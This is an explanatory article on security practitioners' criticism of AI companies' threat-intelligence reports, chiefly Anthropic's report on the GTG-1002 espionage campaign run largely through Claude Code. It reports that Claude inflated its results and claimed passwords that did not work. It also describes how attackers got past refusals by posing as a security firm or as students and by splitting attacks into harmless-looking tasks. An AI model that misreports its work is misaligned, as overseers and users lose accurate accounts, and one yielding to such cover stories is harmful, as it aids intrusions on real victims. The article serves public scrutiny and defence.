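# Security practitioners' criticism of AI companies' threat-intelligence reports for withholding details

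## What does a threat-intelligence report contain, and what do AI companies publish?

A threat-intelligence report is a published account of who is attacking computer systems, how the attackers work, and what defenders can do about it. Government agencies and security firms have issued such reports for many years, and AI companies have recently started to. OpenAI began reporting on misuse of its models in February 2024, and Google and Anthropic published reports on misuse of Gemini and Claude in 2025. The AI companies' reports cover hackers, spies, fraudsters and covert propagandists who used a chatbot or a coding tool for part of their work.

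Many security practitioners complain that AI companies' threat-intelligence reports leave out the details that defenders need to detect attacks and outsiders need to check the companies' claims. The complaint was loudest in November 2025, after Anthropic described an espionage campaign that Claude had largely run. Whether the complaint is fair depends partly on what a full report contains and partly on what an AI company can know.

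### How defenders use a report

An *indicator of compromise* (an indicator, for short) is a trace of an attack that others can search for in their own systems, such as an internet address, a domain name, or a file's hash, which is a short fingerprint of its contents. *Tactics, techniques and procedures* (techniques, for short) describe how an attacker works. An attacker can rent a new server in minutes but changes working methods less readily, so a description of techniques usually stays useful longer than a list of addresses. *MITRE ATT&CK*, a public catalogue, gives attack techniques standard names and numbers. For example, T1190 means breaking in through a flaw in an internet-facing program. Defenders can use a list of these numbers to check which techniques their own monitoring would catch. *Attribution* is the judgement of who is behind an attack, with a stated level of confidence.

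A good example of a full report is NSA, CISA and FBI's *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025), a joint advisory that 23 agencies from 13 countries issued that August. (CISA is the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency.) Critics of Anthropic later used it as a comparison. It describes Chinese state hackers, whom security firms call Salt Typhoon, among other names. They break into the routers of telephone and internet companies, and the data they steal can let Chinese intelligence track people's communications and movements.

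The agencies list about 90 internet addresses that they associate with the attackers' activity between August 2021 and June 2025. They also give hashes for four programs the attackers used to move stolen files. Two detection rules in a format called YARA recognise some of these programs by fragments of text inside them, so they can catch a copy whose hash has changed. A rule in another format, Snort, detects one kind of break-in attempt in network traffic. The advisory also includes commands the attackers typed, several pages on which logs to search and what to look for in them, and an appendix that matches the attackers' steps to ATT&CK numbers.

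An analyst at a telephone company can download the agencies' indicators in STIX, a standard format that security software can read, and load the file into the system that collects the company's logs. The system then searches its records of past connections for the listed addresses. A match is only a lead, because some of the addresses date from 2021 and the attackers may have stopped using them since. For this reason, the agencies advise organisations to vet an address before blocking it. The analyst checks when the connection took place and which machine made it. If the machine is a router, the advisory lists further traces to look for, such as a remote-login service on a port numbered in the pattern 22x22 or a recording of network traffic named "mycap". Several of these on one router would be hard to explain innocently. Even then, the agencies advise against closing the first hole immediately,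 because a partial response can alert the attackers while they still have other ways in.

A report is *actionable* if it lets a defender detect or block something in this way, and *verifiable* if outsiders can check its claims. The advisory is less verifiable than actionable. Anyone who finds one of the listed programs can analyze it to see whether it does what the agencies describe. But the agencies print no evidence for connecting three named Chinese companies with the hacking, or for describing them as suppliers to China's army and its Ministry of State Security. They also do not name the victim in their case study. They acknowledge that how the attackers first get in remains "a critical information gap" and ask readers to send in what they know.

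The advisory is also a high standard for comparison. CISA (2025) says it came from investigations in multiple countries through July 2025, and the agencies thank Cisco, Microsoft, CrowdStrike and Google's security arm, among others, for contributing. The investigators had seen the compromised equipment itself, so the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), one of the partners, could tell network defenders to "take action now to hunt" for the attackers on their own networks.

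AI companies also use indicators that others have reported. OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2024) describes a Russian influence operation that the company began to investigate after reviewing indicators in a Meta threat report. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) says a North Korean group tried to open four Claude accounts while using addresses and domains that Google and the security firm Silent Push had already reported. Anthropic's automated checks immediately banned two of the accounts, and the group abandoned the other two without sending any prompts.

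### What an AI company can see

An AI company's own evidence is mainly *platform logs*, which are its records of accounts, prompts and model outputs. Outsiders cannot see these logs. OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations* (2024) describes the company as having an "intermediate position" because attackers mostly turned to ChatGPT after they had acquired email addresses and social media accounts, and before they released finished malware or posts. Email and internet providers can better observe the earlier stage, and social networks the later one.

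Platform logs can nonetheless contain excellent indicators, because people paste their work into chatbots. The clearest case is in Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (5 November 2025). An Iranian state group that Google tracks as TEMP.Zagros, and others as MuddyWater, was writing its own malware with Gemini's help. When Gemini refused requests, the operators claimed to be students working on a university project or writing a paper. At one point they asked for help with a script that waited for encrypted requests, decrypted them, and carried out commands to transfer files and control a machine remotely. The script contained the group's encryption key and its control domain (the domain through which attackers send orders to their malware). Google used this information to disrupt the wider campaign.

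With the domain, any defender could have searched old records for machines that had contacted it. Google printed neither the domain nor the key.

OpenAI's June report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), describes a similar stroke of luck with a Russian-speaking malware author. The author was careful, signing up with temporary email addresses and using each account for one conversation about one small improvement to the code before abandoning it. But whenever the malware crashed, the author pasted the error and the code into ChatGPT, which revealed the live control servers to OpenAI.

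The logs mostly do not show the victim's network or anything else that happens off the platform. The companies are fairly open about this. In the October report, also titled *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), OpenAI's investigators wrote that they were "not able to independently verify any off-platform activity" by another Russian-speaking group. Anthropic's first report, *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025), covers four cases, and in three of them the company had not confirmed that the scheme ever worked. Outside sources sometimes fill part of the gap. In one of Anthropic's August cases, malware samples appeared on VirusTotal, a public service for scanning suspicious files, within two hours of Claude generating the code.

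This limit has loosened as models have begun to act as well as advise. The lead case in Anthropic's August report involves a criminal it calls GTG-2002. (Anthropic gives GTG numbers to some of the groups that misuse its models.) The criminal used Claude Code, a tool that lets the model run commands, to scan thousands of remote-access points, collect passwords inside victims' networks, copy out data and write ransom notes. When the model carries out the intrusion, the commands and at least some of the results presumably pass through the company's records. Anthropic could estimate that the operation had potentially affected at least 17 organisations in a month, and could describe the kinds of data taken. OpenAI could say much less about code that a user had copied out of a chat window.

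Unlike the other two, Google also runs a large threat-intelligence business. Its November report describes PROMPTSTEAL, malware that the Russian state group APT28 used against Ukraine. The malware uses a language model to write its commands while it is running on the victim's computer. That model is Qwen, reached through the hosting platform Hugging Face, so Gemini's logs would not have recorded the activity, and Google learned of it from the malware.

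### What the three companies published

By October 2025 OpenAI had disrupted and reported over 40 networks. Its case studies follow the order of actor, behaviour, "completions" (what the model produced) and impact. Its October 2024 report comes closest to the conventional form. SC Media's *OpenAI reveals ChatGPT use by CyberAv3ngers, Android malware developers* noted that the report listed techniques and indicators for some of the attackers. One was STORM-0817, an Iranian group debugging Android spyware. OpenAI printed a table with a domain and six file paths on the group's server, and named two Android packages in the text. For the Stop News influence operation, it printed four website domains.

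OpenAI published indicators drawn from platform logs in 2024, which makes it hard to argue that an AI company's reports cannot contain them. But probably few defenders who searched for the domain would have found anything, because the spyware was still in development and the domain had been used for testing.

OpenAI's reports of June and October 2025 have no such table. The June report still describes the Russian-speaking author's malware, which OpenAI named ScopeCreep, in useful detail. The program sent encrypted web traffic over port 80, which normally carries unencrypted traffic. It used a legitimate copy of Python to load a malicious file called python310.dll, and it tried to exempt itself from Windows Defender, the antivirus program built into Windows. A competent analyst could write a detection rule from that description without any address or hash. The three cyber cases in the October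 report are less detailed, and in each of them OpenAI states that it "shared relevant indicators" with partners.

OpenAI sorts behaviour into categories that Microsoft proposed in February 2024 for inclusion in ATT&CK. They are specific to large language models (LLMs) and include "LLM-aided development" and "LLM-informed reconnaissance". A standard ATT&CK entry such as T1190 describes something that happens to the victim and may appear in the victim's logs, whereas "LLM-aided development" happens between an attacker and a chatbot, where no victim can look for it. The categories are useful for tracking how criminals use AI, but defenders have to work from the accompanying descriptions, which vary in usefulness. "Asking why a bash code snippet returns an error" (bash is a command language) is of no use for detection, while a request for PowerShell commands that add exclusions to Windows Defender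 is of some use.

OpenAI is cautious about attribution. It tied accounts to two Chinese groups, Keyhole Panda and Vixen Panda, because the accounts used infrastructure related to those groups. A cluster of Korean-language accounts was consistent with what the security industry knows about North Korean hackers, but OpenAI declined to attribute the accounts to them independently.

Google names the most groups. Besides APT28 and TEMP.Zagros, its November 2025 report covers APT41 (Chinese), APT42 (Iranian) and two North Korean groups, UNC1069 and UNC4899. It is also the only one of these reports to print attackers' prompts at length. It gives in full two prompts that PROMPTSTEAL sends to its model, and quotes a few phrases from a user linked to China who pretended to be in a hacking competition. The report has no indicator table, but a few file names in the text would serve as indicators, including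 thinking_robot_log.txt, a log that the experimental program PROMPTFLUX leaves in a computer's temporary folder. The report updates one from January 2025, in which Google Threat Intelligence Group found that attackers were using Gemini to save time, not to do anything new.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists two threat reports that the company published before November 2025. The March report is a short summary, with a separate paper on its main case, an influence operation for hire. The summary names no attackers and includes no indicators or prompts. The August report is much longer and describes GTG-2002's extortion campaign phase by phase. It includes attacker instructions and ransom notes that Anthropic labels "simulated", so they are reconstructions, not evidence. It also reports that a Chinese group attacking Vietnamese telecommunications and government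 systems used Claude across 12 of the 14 ATT&CK tactics, the broad stages into which ATT&CK sorts techniques, but it does not give the technique numbers.

Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Thwarts Hacker Attempts to Misuse Claude AI for Cybercrime* (2025) observed that the company "did not publish technical indicators such as IPs or prompts". That is nearly right, though Anthropic did publish the dark-web address and contact email of a ransomware seller, GTG-5004, and the name of a Telegram bot that helped romance scammers. These details identify a shop and a service, but they would not help a hospital find out whether GTG-2002 had been in its network.

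| Report | Names the actor? | Describes techniques? | Publishes indicators? | Quotes prompts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSA, CISA and FBI, August 2025 | Yes, with three companies | In detail, with ATT&CK numbers | About 90 addresses, file hashes, detection rules | Not applicable |
| OpenAI, October 2024 | Mostly | Yes, in language-model categories | For some cases | Paraphrased |
| OpenAI, June 2025 | Some | Yes, with detail on one malware family | No table | Paraphrased |
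| OpenAI, October 2025 | Some, cautiously | Yes, in language-model categories | No table; shared with partners | Paraphrased |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | No | In general terms | No | No |
| Anthropic, August 2025 | Mostly by GTG number or description | Yes, without ATT&CK technique numbers | No table; a few stray items | "Simulated" only |
| Google Threat Intelligence Group, November 2025 | Mostly | Yes | No table; a few file names | Some, two in full |

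A company with a blank in the indicator column may still have had indicators to share. Both OpenAI and Anthropic practised *private sharing*, which means giving indicators to selected firms and authorities under agreement instead of publishing them. In the GTG-2002 case, Anthropic gave technical indicators to "key partners". When it announced the August report, Anthropic (2025) said it had also shared details of its findings, "including indicators of misuse", with other organisations' safety teams. On its *Threat Intelligence* page, which sets out its procedure, Anthropic commits to sharing what it learns with governments, partners and the public "when relevant". Neither company published the indicators it had shared in these cases, so defenders who had not received them privately could not search for them.

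## What did critics find missing from Anthropic's November 2025 espionage report?

On 13 November 2025 Anthropic published a 13-page report on an espionage campaign in which, it said, Claude had done most of the hacking. Like the company's August report, it had no table of indicators, but it made much bigger claims. Security practitioners soon criticised it on LinkedIn, X and Mastodon.

Some critics said defenders could not use the report, others said outsiders could not check it, and others said Anthropic had written it to sell Claude or bring about regulation. These complaints need different remedies. For example, a list of internet addresses would help defenders but would not show how much of the work Claude had done.

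### What Anthropic reported

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions, but some press accounts overstated the number. The opening of CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* says the group breached at least 30 organisations, and AFP's *Anthropic says Chinese state hackers deployed AI for autonomous attacks* (2025) says it stole data from approximately 30. Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* (2025) correctly reported "several" break-ins.

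The attackers built a program that directed many copies of Claude Code and connected them to ordinary security-testing tools. A person chose a target. Claude then surveyed the target's systems, looked for weaknesses, collected and tried passwords, and sorted stolen data by intelligence value. To get around Claude's safeguards, the attackers claimed to work for a legitimate security firm and split the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless. Claude frequently overstated its results and sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work.

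Anthropic put Claude's share of the "tactical" work at 80 to 90%. People approved the move from surveying a target to attacking it, the use of stolen passwords, and the final choice of data to take. Anthropic's blog post of the same title (2025), which announced the report, gives an estimate of "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points per hacking campaign" and says Anthropic held its attribution to China with "high confidence". The report itself states the attribution as fact.

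Two Anthropic employees later filled some of the gaps. Jacob Klein, who leads the threat-intelligence team, spoke to CyberScoop soon after publication. Logan Graham, who leads the team that tests Claude for dangerous capabilities, testified under oath to Congress on 17 December. The House Committee on Homeland Security published his testimony in *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026).

| Detail | In the November report | Added by Klein or Graham |
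|---|---|---|
| Indicators | None | None in public; shared privately with partners |
| Attackers' tools | Types only, such as network scanners and password crackers | No names |
| Victims | Sectors only | No names |
| Prompts | A summary of the cover story | No text |
| How Anthropic noticed | The "sustained nature" of the attack triggered detection | An automated system prompted a human investigation, within two weeks of the first confirmed attack |
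| Grounds for attribution | None | Infrastructure, choice of targets, working hours |
| How Anthropic measured the 80 to 90% | Three kinds of data, no method | No method |

### Defenders had nothing to search for

Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, wrote on LinkedIn the day after publication that the report had no indicators of compromise (IOCs) and that its techniques were "all off-the-shelf things which have existing detections". He added, "In terms of actionable intelligence, there's nothing in the report." A consultant who posts as Kostas T wrote in a comment that The Stack quoted that Anthropic "didn't give defenders a single IOC", and he scored the report "90% Flex 10% Value". Beaumont's point about existing detections somewhat weakens his complaint about missing indicators, because indicators add less if existing tools already catch the techniques.

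The most detailed criticism came on 16 November from an offensive-security specialist who blogs as djnn and who thought the paper "smells like bullshit". According to djnn, it had none of the usual contents of a threat-intelligence report, such as file hashes and ATT&CK numbers. djnn also complained that Anthropic had not said what information the attackers had taken, who was at risk, or how an emergency response team could recognise an AI agent in its network.

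That criticism is a little unfair, because the report lists the sectors at risk and the kinds of data taken, such as password hashes and system configurations. But the question of how to recognise an AI agent is a very good one, and the report has almost nothing on it. Indicators would not answer it either. Defenders would need to know what Claude's activity looked like from the victim's side, such as how quickly requests arrived, in what order, and what traces Claude's mistakes left in the logs.

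Toby Murray, a researcher at the University of Melbourne, wrote in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* (2025) that without indicators, organisations cannot tell whether they too were victims. He contrasted Anthropic's report with the August advisory from CISA and its partners.

Anthropic had notified affected organisations "as appropriate", but this seems insufficient even if the victims already knew of the attack. Anthropic reported finding evidence that GTG-1002 had passed its access to other teams for longer operations. If those teams did not use Claude, Anthropic's platform logs would not show what they did next, and only the victims could look for them.

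The Stack contrasted Anthropic's report with one the security firm Volexity published on 8 October about a suspected Chinese group called UTA0388. Volexity, unlike Anthropic, published indicators. It had evidence from the attacks themselves and inferred that the group was using a language model from signs such as "nonsensical decisions" and the pace of the campaign. Anthropic worked from platform logs, so it could see how the model was used but had to infer what happened in the attacks.

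### Outsiders could not check the claims

Martin Zugec of the security firm Bitdefender said in the BBC's *AI firm claims Chinese spies used its tech to automate cyber attacks* that Anthropic's report "makes bold, speculative claims but doesn't supply verifiable threat intelligence evidence". He agreed that AI attacks were a growing concern, and wanted more information so that defenders could judge how dangerous they were.

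In *Anthropic's AI disclosure*, an SC Media column written within a day of the report's publication, Mike Bell of Suzu Labs said the claims would be stronger with indicators, statements from victims, confirmation by a government agency, analysis by independent researchers, and more detail on how Anthropic had detected the attack. He also pointed out that their absence did not make the claims false.

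Critics doubted the 80 to 90% figure most. In Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, refused to believe that attackers could get models to "jump through hoops that nobody else can". He asked why the models gave attackers what they wanted 90% of the time when everyone else got "ass-kissing, stonewalling, and acid trips", meaning flattery, refusals and hallucinations.

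Tentler's scepticism came from long experience, but he seems to have misread the number as a success rate. It measures Claude's share of the work, including work that failed. Bell estimated that the group broke into only 10 to 17% of its targets, and Anthropic acknowledged that Claude had hallucinated for the attackers too. An attacker trying 30 targets at once can also tolerate a much less reliable model than a programmer who needs one program to work.

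A better objection is that Anthropic did not make clear what the percentage was a percentage of. It is a share of "tactical operations" in the report, of "the campaign" in the blog post, and of "campaign tasks" in Graham's written testimony. In his spoken testimony, Graham applied the figure to work that people previously had to do. As evidence, Anthropic cited "operational tempo, request volumes, and activity patterns". Such data could show that software was doing much of the work, but it is not obvious how they would yield 80% rather than 60% or 95%.

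Two worked examples in the report show why Claude's share of the work is hard to measure. In one, Claude works for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. In the other, Claude works for two to six hours and the operator for five to twenty minutes. Claude therefore accounts for between 86% and 99% of the time counted. But neither example counts the time people spent building the framework, and including it could make Claude's share far lower.

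Klein told CyberScoop that building the framework was the hardest part of the system and was "human intensive". People also reviewed Claude's output between stages. For instance, after Claude listed a target's systems, it did not start testing them until the operator had looked at the list. Klein estimated that the same work would otherwise have taken about ten people, but he said the operation was "not fully automatic or fully agentic".

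In SecureWorld's *Anthropic*, Klein made the human role sound smaller, describing operators who mostly gave short commands such as "Yes, continue" and "Are you sure about that?" Both of his descriptions could be accurate, because an operator can study results for ten minutes before typing a two-word command, and Anthropic's logs would record only the command. So even Anthropic probably cannot measure the human share of the work very well, particularly as the attackers had to check for themselves which of Claude's claimed results were real.

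Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but wrote on LinkedIn that "we still don't know which tasks were truly accelerated by AI". She also wanted to know how often people had intervened and where the model had hallucinated, and suggested that prompts, code samples and examples of failures would help. That material would let outsiders judge what Claude contributed, whereas the addresses and hashes Beaumont wanted would mainly help them find the intrusions.

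### The correction of 14 November

Anthropic's blog post originally gave Claude's peak speed as "thousands of requests per second". The next day the company changed this to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second" and added a note at the foot of the page acknowledging the error. The first rate is at least hundreds of times higher than the second.

An outsider might have found the original figure implausible, but only Anthropic had the logs needed to correct it. Bell accepted the figure and concluded that the operation must have been expensive and that its initial escape from detection was puzzling. Both inferences are much weaker at a few requests per second. Rob T. Lee still repeated the withdrawn rate after the December hearing in *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model*, an article for the SANS Institute, which trains security staff.

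Anthropic deserves some credit for correcting the error quickly and openly. But speed was one of its main reasons for concluding that Claude had acted autonomously, and it kept that conclusion after correcting the number. The corrected post still describes the speed as impossible for human hackers to match. That is probably true of a person typing, but ordinary scanning software can easily send several requests per second, so the corrected rate is weak evidence that an AI was making the decisions. Claude's output, which Anthropic has and outsiders do not, would be much better evidence.

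### The attribution to China

China's government denied involvement. *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star, quotes the foreign ministry spokesperson Lin Jian objecting to "accusations made without evidence". China regularly rejects accusations of hacking, so the denial is weak evidence that it wasn't involved, but Anthropic made it easy to deny the accusation by publishing no grounds for it.

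Klein gave CyberScoop several reasons for linking the group to the Chinese state. Its infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored hackers, and its targets matched the likely interests of China's Ministry of State Security. Its operators mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off, and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday. Klein said there was further evidence he could not disclose. In December Graham added that the operators took lunch breaks, and that the network they used to hide their origin had provided technical evidence.

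Working hours are the weakest of these grounds. People in Singapore and Perth share China's time zone, and an impostor could imitate a Chinese working week, including its holidays. Overlapping infrastructure is usually much stronger evidence. If Anthropic had published the group's addresses, other researchers could have checked for overlap by comparing them with those in earlier reports.

Some observers doubted the attribution, or at least found it odd, because a Chinese state group would presumably prefer a model that an American company could not monitor. The researcher known as The Grugq asked why, if China was doing so well in AI, its hackers had to use Anthropic. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, suggested to CyberScoop that the hackers wanted people to notice them, as a message to Washington. Graham thought they probably chose Claude because it was good at coding and at working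 on its own. This seems more likely, because OpenAI and Google had already reported Chinese state groups using their models.

### Was it marketing?

Daniel Card, a cybersecurity professional, dismissed the report on X as a marketing stunt, according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. Senator Chris Murphy reacted to the news by demanding that AI regulation become a national priority "tomorrow". Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told Murphy that he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", meaning rules that benefit the established companies. LeCun accused Anthropic of "scaring everyone with dubious studies" to get open-source models regulated out of existence.

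Critics based these charges on Anthropic's commercial interests and past claims, not on evidence about the campaign itself. The BBC observed that AI companies and security firms both gain customers from stories about AI hacking, and Anthropic's report does end by urging security teams to try AI for defence. The Stack noted that in 2024 Jason Clinton, then Anthropic's chief information security officer, wrote that the company's Opus model could find complex security flaws with "trivial prompting". The researcher Sean Heelan then pointed out that Opus appeared to have invented both the flaw in Clinton's example and its patch. That episode is a good reason to want evidence from Anthropic, but it does not show that the company exaggerated in 2025.

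Graham used the case in Congress to argue for government testing of AI models and for keeping advanced chips from China, so the case served Anthropic's policy aims. But his main recommendations did not include the restrictions on open-source models that LeCun had alleged. LeCun also had an interest, since Meta released openly available models.

Anthropic's commercial motive does not determine whether its claims are true, since a company can profit from publishing something accurate. Anthropic also admitted things in the report that an advertisement would probably have left out, such as the fact that attackers fooled Claude with a simple cover story. Still, the motive is a reason to rely less on the company's word, which makes independent checking more important. Publishing indicators would not remove the suspicion, and confirmation from a victim or a government agency with nothing to sell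 would do more to reduce it.

### Who found the report valuable

Many people welcomed the report despite its gaps. Lee wrote that Anthropic "did everything right". Trey Ford of the security firm Bugcrowd told Enterprise Security Tech that "sunshine is the best disinfectant" and that publishing such cases helped everyone improve. CyberScoop reported that the House Homeland Security Committee commended Anthropic for the disclosure in the letter asking its chief executive to testify.

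Others thought the critics were focusing on the wrong thing. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia University and NYU, agreed that the attacks were "trivial" but worried that the AI had largely coordinated them. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University suspected that Anthropic had overstated Claude's autonomy, but he found many details plausible and still thought the case concerning. Murray, despite his criticism, called the report a timely reminder to invest in security.

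Most of this praise is compatible with Beaumont's complaint, because the people who praised the report had other uses for it. Bell thought the technical description valuable for threat modelling, or working out in advance how an attacker might proceed. Teddy Nemeroff argued in Just Security that Anthropic's openness would help AI companies work together to prevent similar incidents. Even without any indicators from this attack, an AI company can look for accounts that split an attack into innocent-looking tasks.

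## Why do AI companies withhold details, and are the reasons good?

Anthropic chose not to publish the indicators it collected from the GTG-1002 campaign. Jacob Klein told CyberScoop that the company was sharing them "within private circles" but not with the general public. He gave no reason in the remarks that CyberScoop quoted.

None of the three companies appears to have given a full explanation since. Logan Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security in December 2025 that AI companies and government need "good and quick and sensitive channels" for information about new kinds of attack. "Sensitive" suggests he thought some of this information should not be published, but he did not say what harm publishing it would do. In April 2026 Klein told a security conference that "there is a trade-off that we have to balance out", according to SiliconANGLE's *Mythos remains a mystery as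 security world faces rising threats, agentic attacks* (2026). He was talking about Mythos, an Anthropic model that is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so the remark is only weak evidence of how he thinks about indicators.

OpenAI's investigators have said that attackers change their behaviour to avoid detection, but have not given this as the reason for withholding indicators. Google may have a commercial reason, because it sells threat intelligence. Joyce (2026), in *Testimony of Sandra Joyce*, told Congress that the Google group she leads defends "Google, our users, and customers". But Google's security arm contributed to the free Salt Typhoon advisory, so selling intelligence evidently does not rule out publishing it.

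Outsiders have suggested other reasons. In a discussion of the November report on the forum Hacker News, one commenter assumed that government agencies and security experts would get fuller versions of such reports. Another suspected that Anthropic was not allowed to share the details. Klein's comments suggest otherwise for the indicators, because he described what Anthropic wanted rather than what it was allowed to do. But the second commenter may be right about some of the evidence for the attribution to China, which Klein said he could not divulge.

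*AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity’s Cynicism Problem*, a blog post by the research firm Forrester, offers a different defence. OpenAI and Anthropic are not security vendors, yet critics expect their reports to match those of the best security vendors, which themselves often share details only under non-disclosure agreements. This is a fair excuse for an unconventional report, but a poor one for withholding indicators that Anthropic had already collected and sent to partners, since publishing them would have taken little extra work. Anthropic (2025) had also said in August that it discusses such incidents publicly to help industry, government and researchers "strengthen their own defences".

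### How private sharing works

Companies that share indicators privately usually agree first on what each recipient may do with them. Many use the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that show how far a recipient may pass information on. FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams, maintains the standard. Its *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* gives the purpose as "greater sharing of potentially sensitive information". The idea is that people share more when they can limit where the information goes.

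| Label | Who may have the information |
|---|---|
| RED | Only the people taking part in the exchange |
| AMBER+STRICT | The recipient's own organisation |
| AMBER | The recipient's organisation and its clients, if they need to know |
| GREEN | The wider security community, but not the public |
| CLEAR | Anyone |

AMBER+STRICT is a recent addition, introduced in version 2.0 of the standard, as the SANS Internet Storm Center explains. doc.surf's *Traffic Light Protocol* notes that plain AMBER lets recipients inform their clients, which can matter a great deal to a small organisation. Suppose Anthropic sends the address of an attacker's server to a security firm that protects 200 hospitals. The firm may warn the hospitals under AMBER but not under AMBER+STRICT. Under GREEN, it could also warn hospitals that are not its clients. Anthropic does not appear to have said which labels it used for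 GTG-1002, if any, so outsiders cannot tell how widely the indicators were shared.

Klein said the recipients were technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with Anthropic. Graham said they included other leading AI companies, which could look for similar campaigns on their own platforms. This is a good use of private sharing, because a group that loses its Claude accounts can try ChatGPT the next day, and only OpenAI can search OpenAI's logs.

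Companies also share through Information Sharing and Analysis Centers, in which organisations from one sector, such as health care or energy, pool what they know about threats. Royal Hansen, a Google vice president, urged more of this sharing at the December hearing. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 also encourages it by giving companies privacy and liability protections when they share threat data. At the time of the hearing, the act was due to expire on 30 January 2026.

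Small organisations are the least likely to have an agreement with an AI company. Michael Coates, a former head of security at Mozilla, testified that AI was exposing hospitals, schools and small businesses to attacks once reserved for critical infrastructure, while many of them still relied on slow or manual processes. A public list of addresses would be of limited use to them because many have nobody to search their logs. They would probably benefit more if their security supplier had the list and searched for them, which private sharing can achieve as long as it includes the supplier.

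Independent researchers lose more, and so does everyone who relies on them to connect one case with another. For example, in 2024 OpenAI banned an influence operation that it called A2Z. Ben Nimmo, OpenAI's principal investigator, said at an OpenAI event that the operation's social media accounts stopped posting for about ten weeks and then resumed with text from some other source. Months later, Anthropic published a report on an operation it had banned, and OpenAI recognised the same actor. In its October 2025 report, OpenAI thanked Anthropic for the "timely and detailed reporting" that had made the connection possible. OpenAI learned something new from a public report about an actor it had already investigated, which suggests that a good deal of information is probably not shared through private channels.

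Outsiders also cannot judge how well private sharing works. At the hearing, one congressman asked Graham which part of the Department of Homeland Security deserved thanks for working with Anthropic, and another asked what the department could see of such incidents. Graham could not answer either question. He tests models and does not run the sharing programme, so this is weak evidence of a problem, but the committee did not learn that day whether the arrangement worked.

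### Do indicators go stale too quickly?

Attackers can replace much of what indicators identify. David Bianco, a security analyst, ranked indicators by the cost of doing so in his "Pyramid of Pain" (2013). The pain is the attacker's, and it comes when defenders learn to detect something and the attacker has to replace it. From cheapest to most expensive, the levels are:

1. File hashes. Changing a single byte of a file gives it a new hash.
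2. Internet addresses. The attacker rents another server.
3. Domain names. The attacker registers another one, which costs a little money and time.
4. Traces in network traffic or on a machine, such as an unusual file name. The attacker has to work out what gave the malware away and rewrite it.
5. Tools. The attacker has to find or write another tool and learn to use it.
6. Techniques. The attacker has to learn a new way of working.

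AI seems to be making indicators at the lower levels even easier for attackers to change. In September 2026 Anthropic described GTG-20006, a Russian espionage group that had AI agents check whether security products detected its malware. When a product did, the agents modified and rebuilt the malware until it went undetected. Other automated workflows registered domains and set up the servers that sent phishing emails. A list of hashes would help block attacks from a group like this only briefly.

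However, old indicators remain useful for finding past intrusions. If a company's server contacted an attacker's machine in September 2025, the record stays in that month's logs whatever the attacker does afterwards. Anthropic published its report about two months after detecting GTG-1002, so a company that kept its logs for three months could still have searched them. Many companies will have deleted those logs by now, so the fact that indicators go stale is a reason to publish them quickly.

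A better objection to publishing addresses in this case is that some of those in Anthropic's logs may belong to relays that never touched a victim, because the attackers reached Claude through a network that hid their origin. Searching for those addresses would find nothing. But Claude also confirmed some flaws by making the target's server contact a machine that the attackers controlled. That machine's address could appear in both Claude's commands and the victim's logs, which would make it an excellent indicator.

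Staleness cannot explain why Anthropic gave indicators to partners but not to the public, because indicators go stale equally fast for both. Staleness is a better argument for publishing techniques, which are at the top of Bianco's pyramid, and Anthropic has since published some. In a 2026 study, it analysed 832 accounts it had banned over a one-year period for violating its rules on cyber activity. Defenders can use such a study to decide what to monitor, but a bank that wants to know whether GTG-1002 was in its network still needs details of that campaign.

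### Were the tools too common to matter?

Anthropic reported that GTG-1002 had relied overwhelmingly on open-source security testing tools and used little custom malware. A reader called KC, commenting on *AI as Cyberattacker* (Schneier, 2025), asked whether defenders therefore needed indicators at all, or needed to understand the attack's speed and scale. KC also cited the security researcher Marcus Hutchins as saying that most organisations mainly need better basic defences.

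The attackers' use of publicly available tools is a good reason not to publish hashes of those tools. Anyone can download the same files, and Graham noted that legitimate defenders use many of them. But it also makes the attackers' IP addresses more useful to publish. A security team that sees a common scanner probing its servers will probably ignore it, because such scans happen all the time. If the team knew that the scan came from GTG-1002's server, it would investigate.

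Beaumont used the same fact to argue that the campaign was less important than Anthropic claimed. Graham in effect answered that the attackers had used old methods at a new scale. That position is consistent, but it makes the report's lack of detail on pace and sequence harder to defend.

### Would publication tip off attackers?

GTG-1002 presumably knew that Anthropic had caught it, because Anthropic banned its accounts within about ten days of starting to investigate. The group would not have known which of its servers Anthropic had identified. It could use a published list to see which servers to abandon and which unlisted ones might still be safe. This is a good reason to delay publication while victims remove the intruders or the authorities watch a server. The reason becomes weaker every week, and a careful group would abandon everything it had used with the banned accounts anyway.

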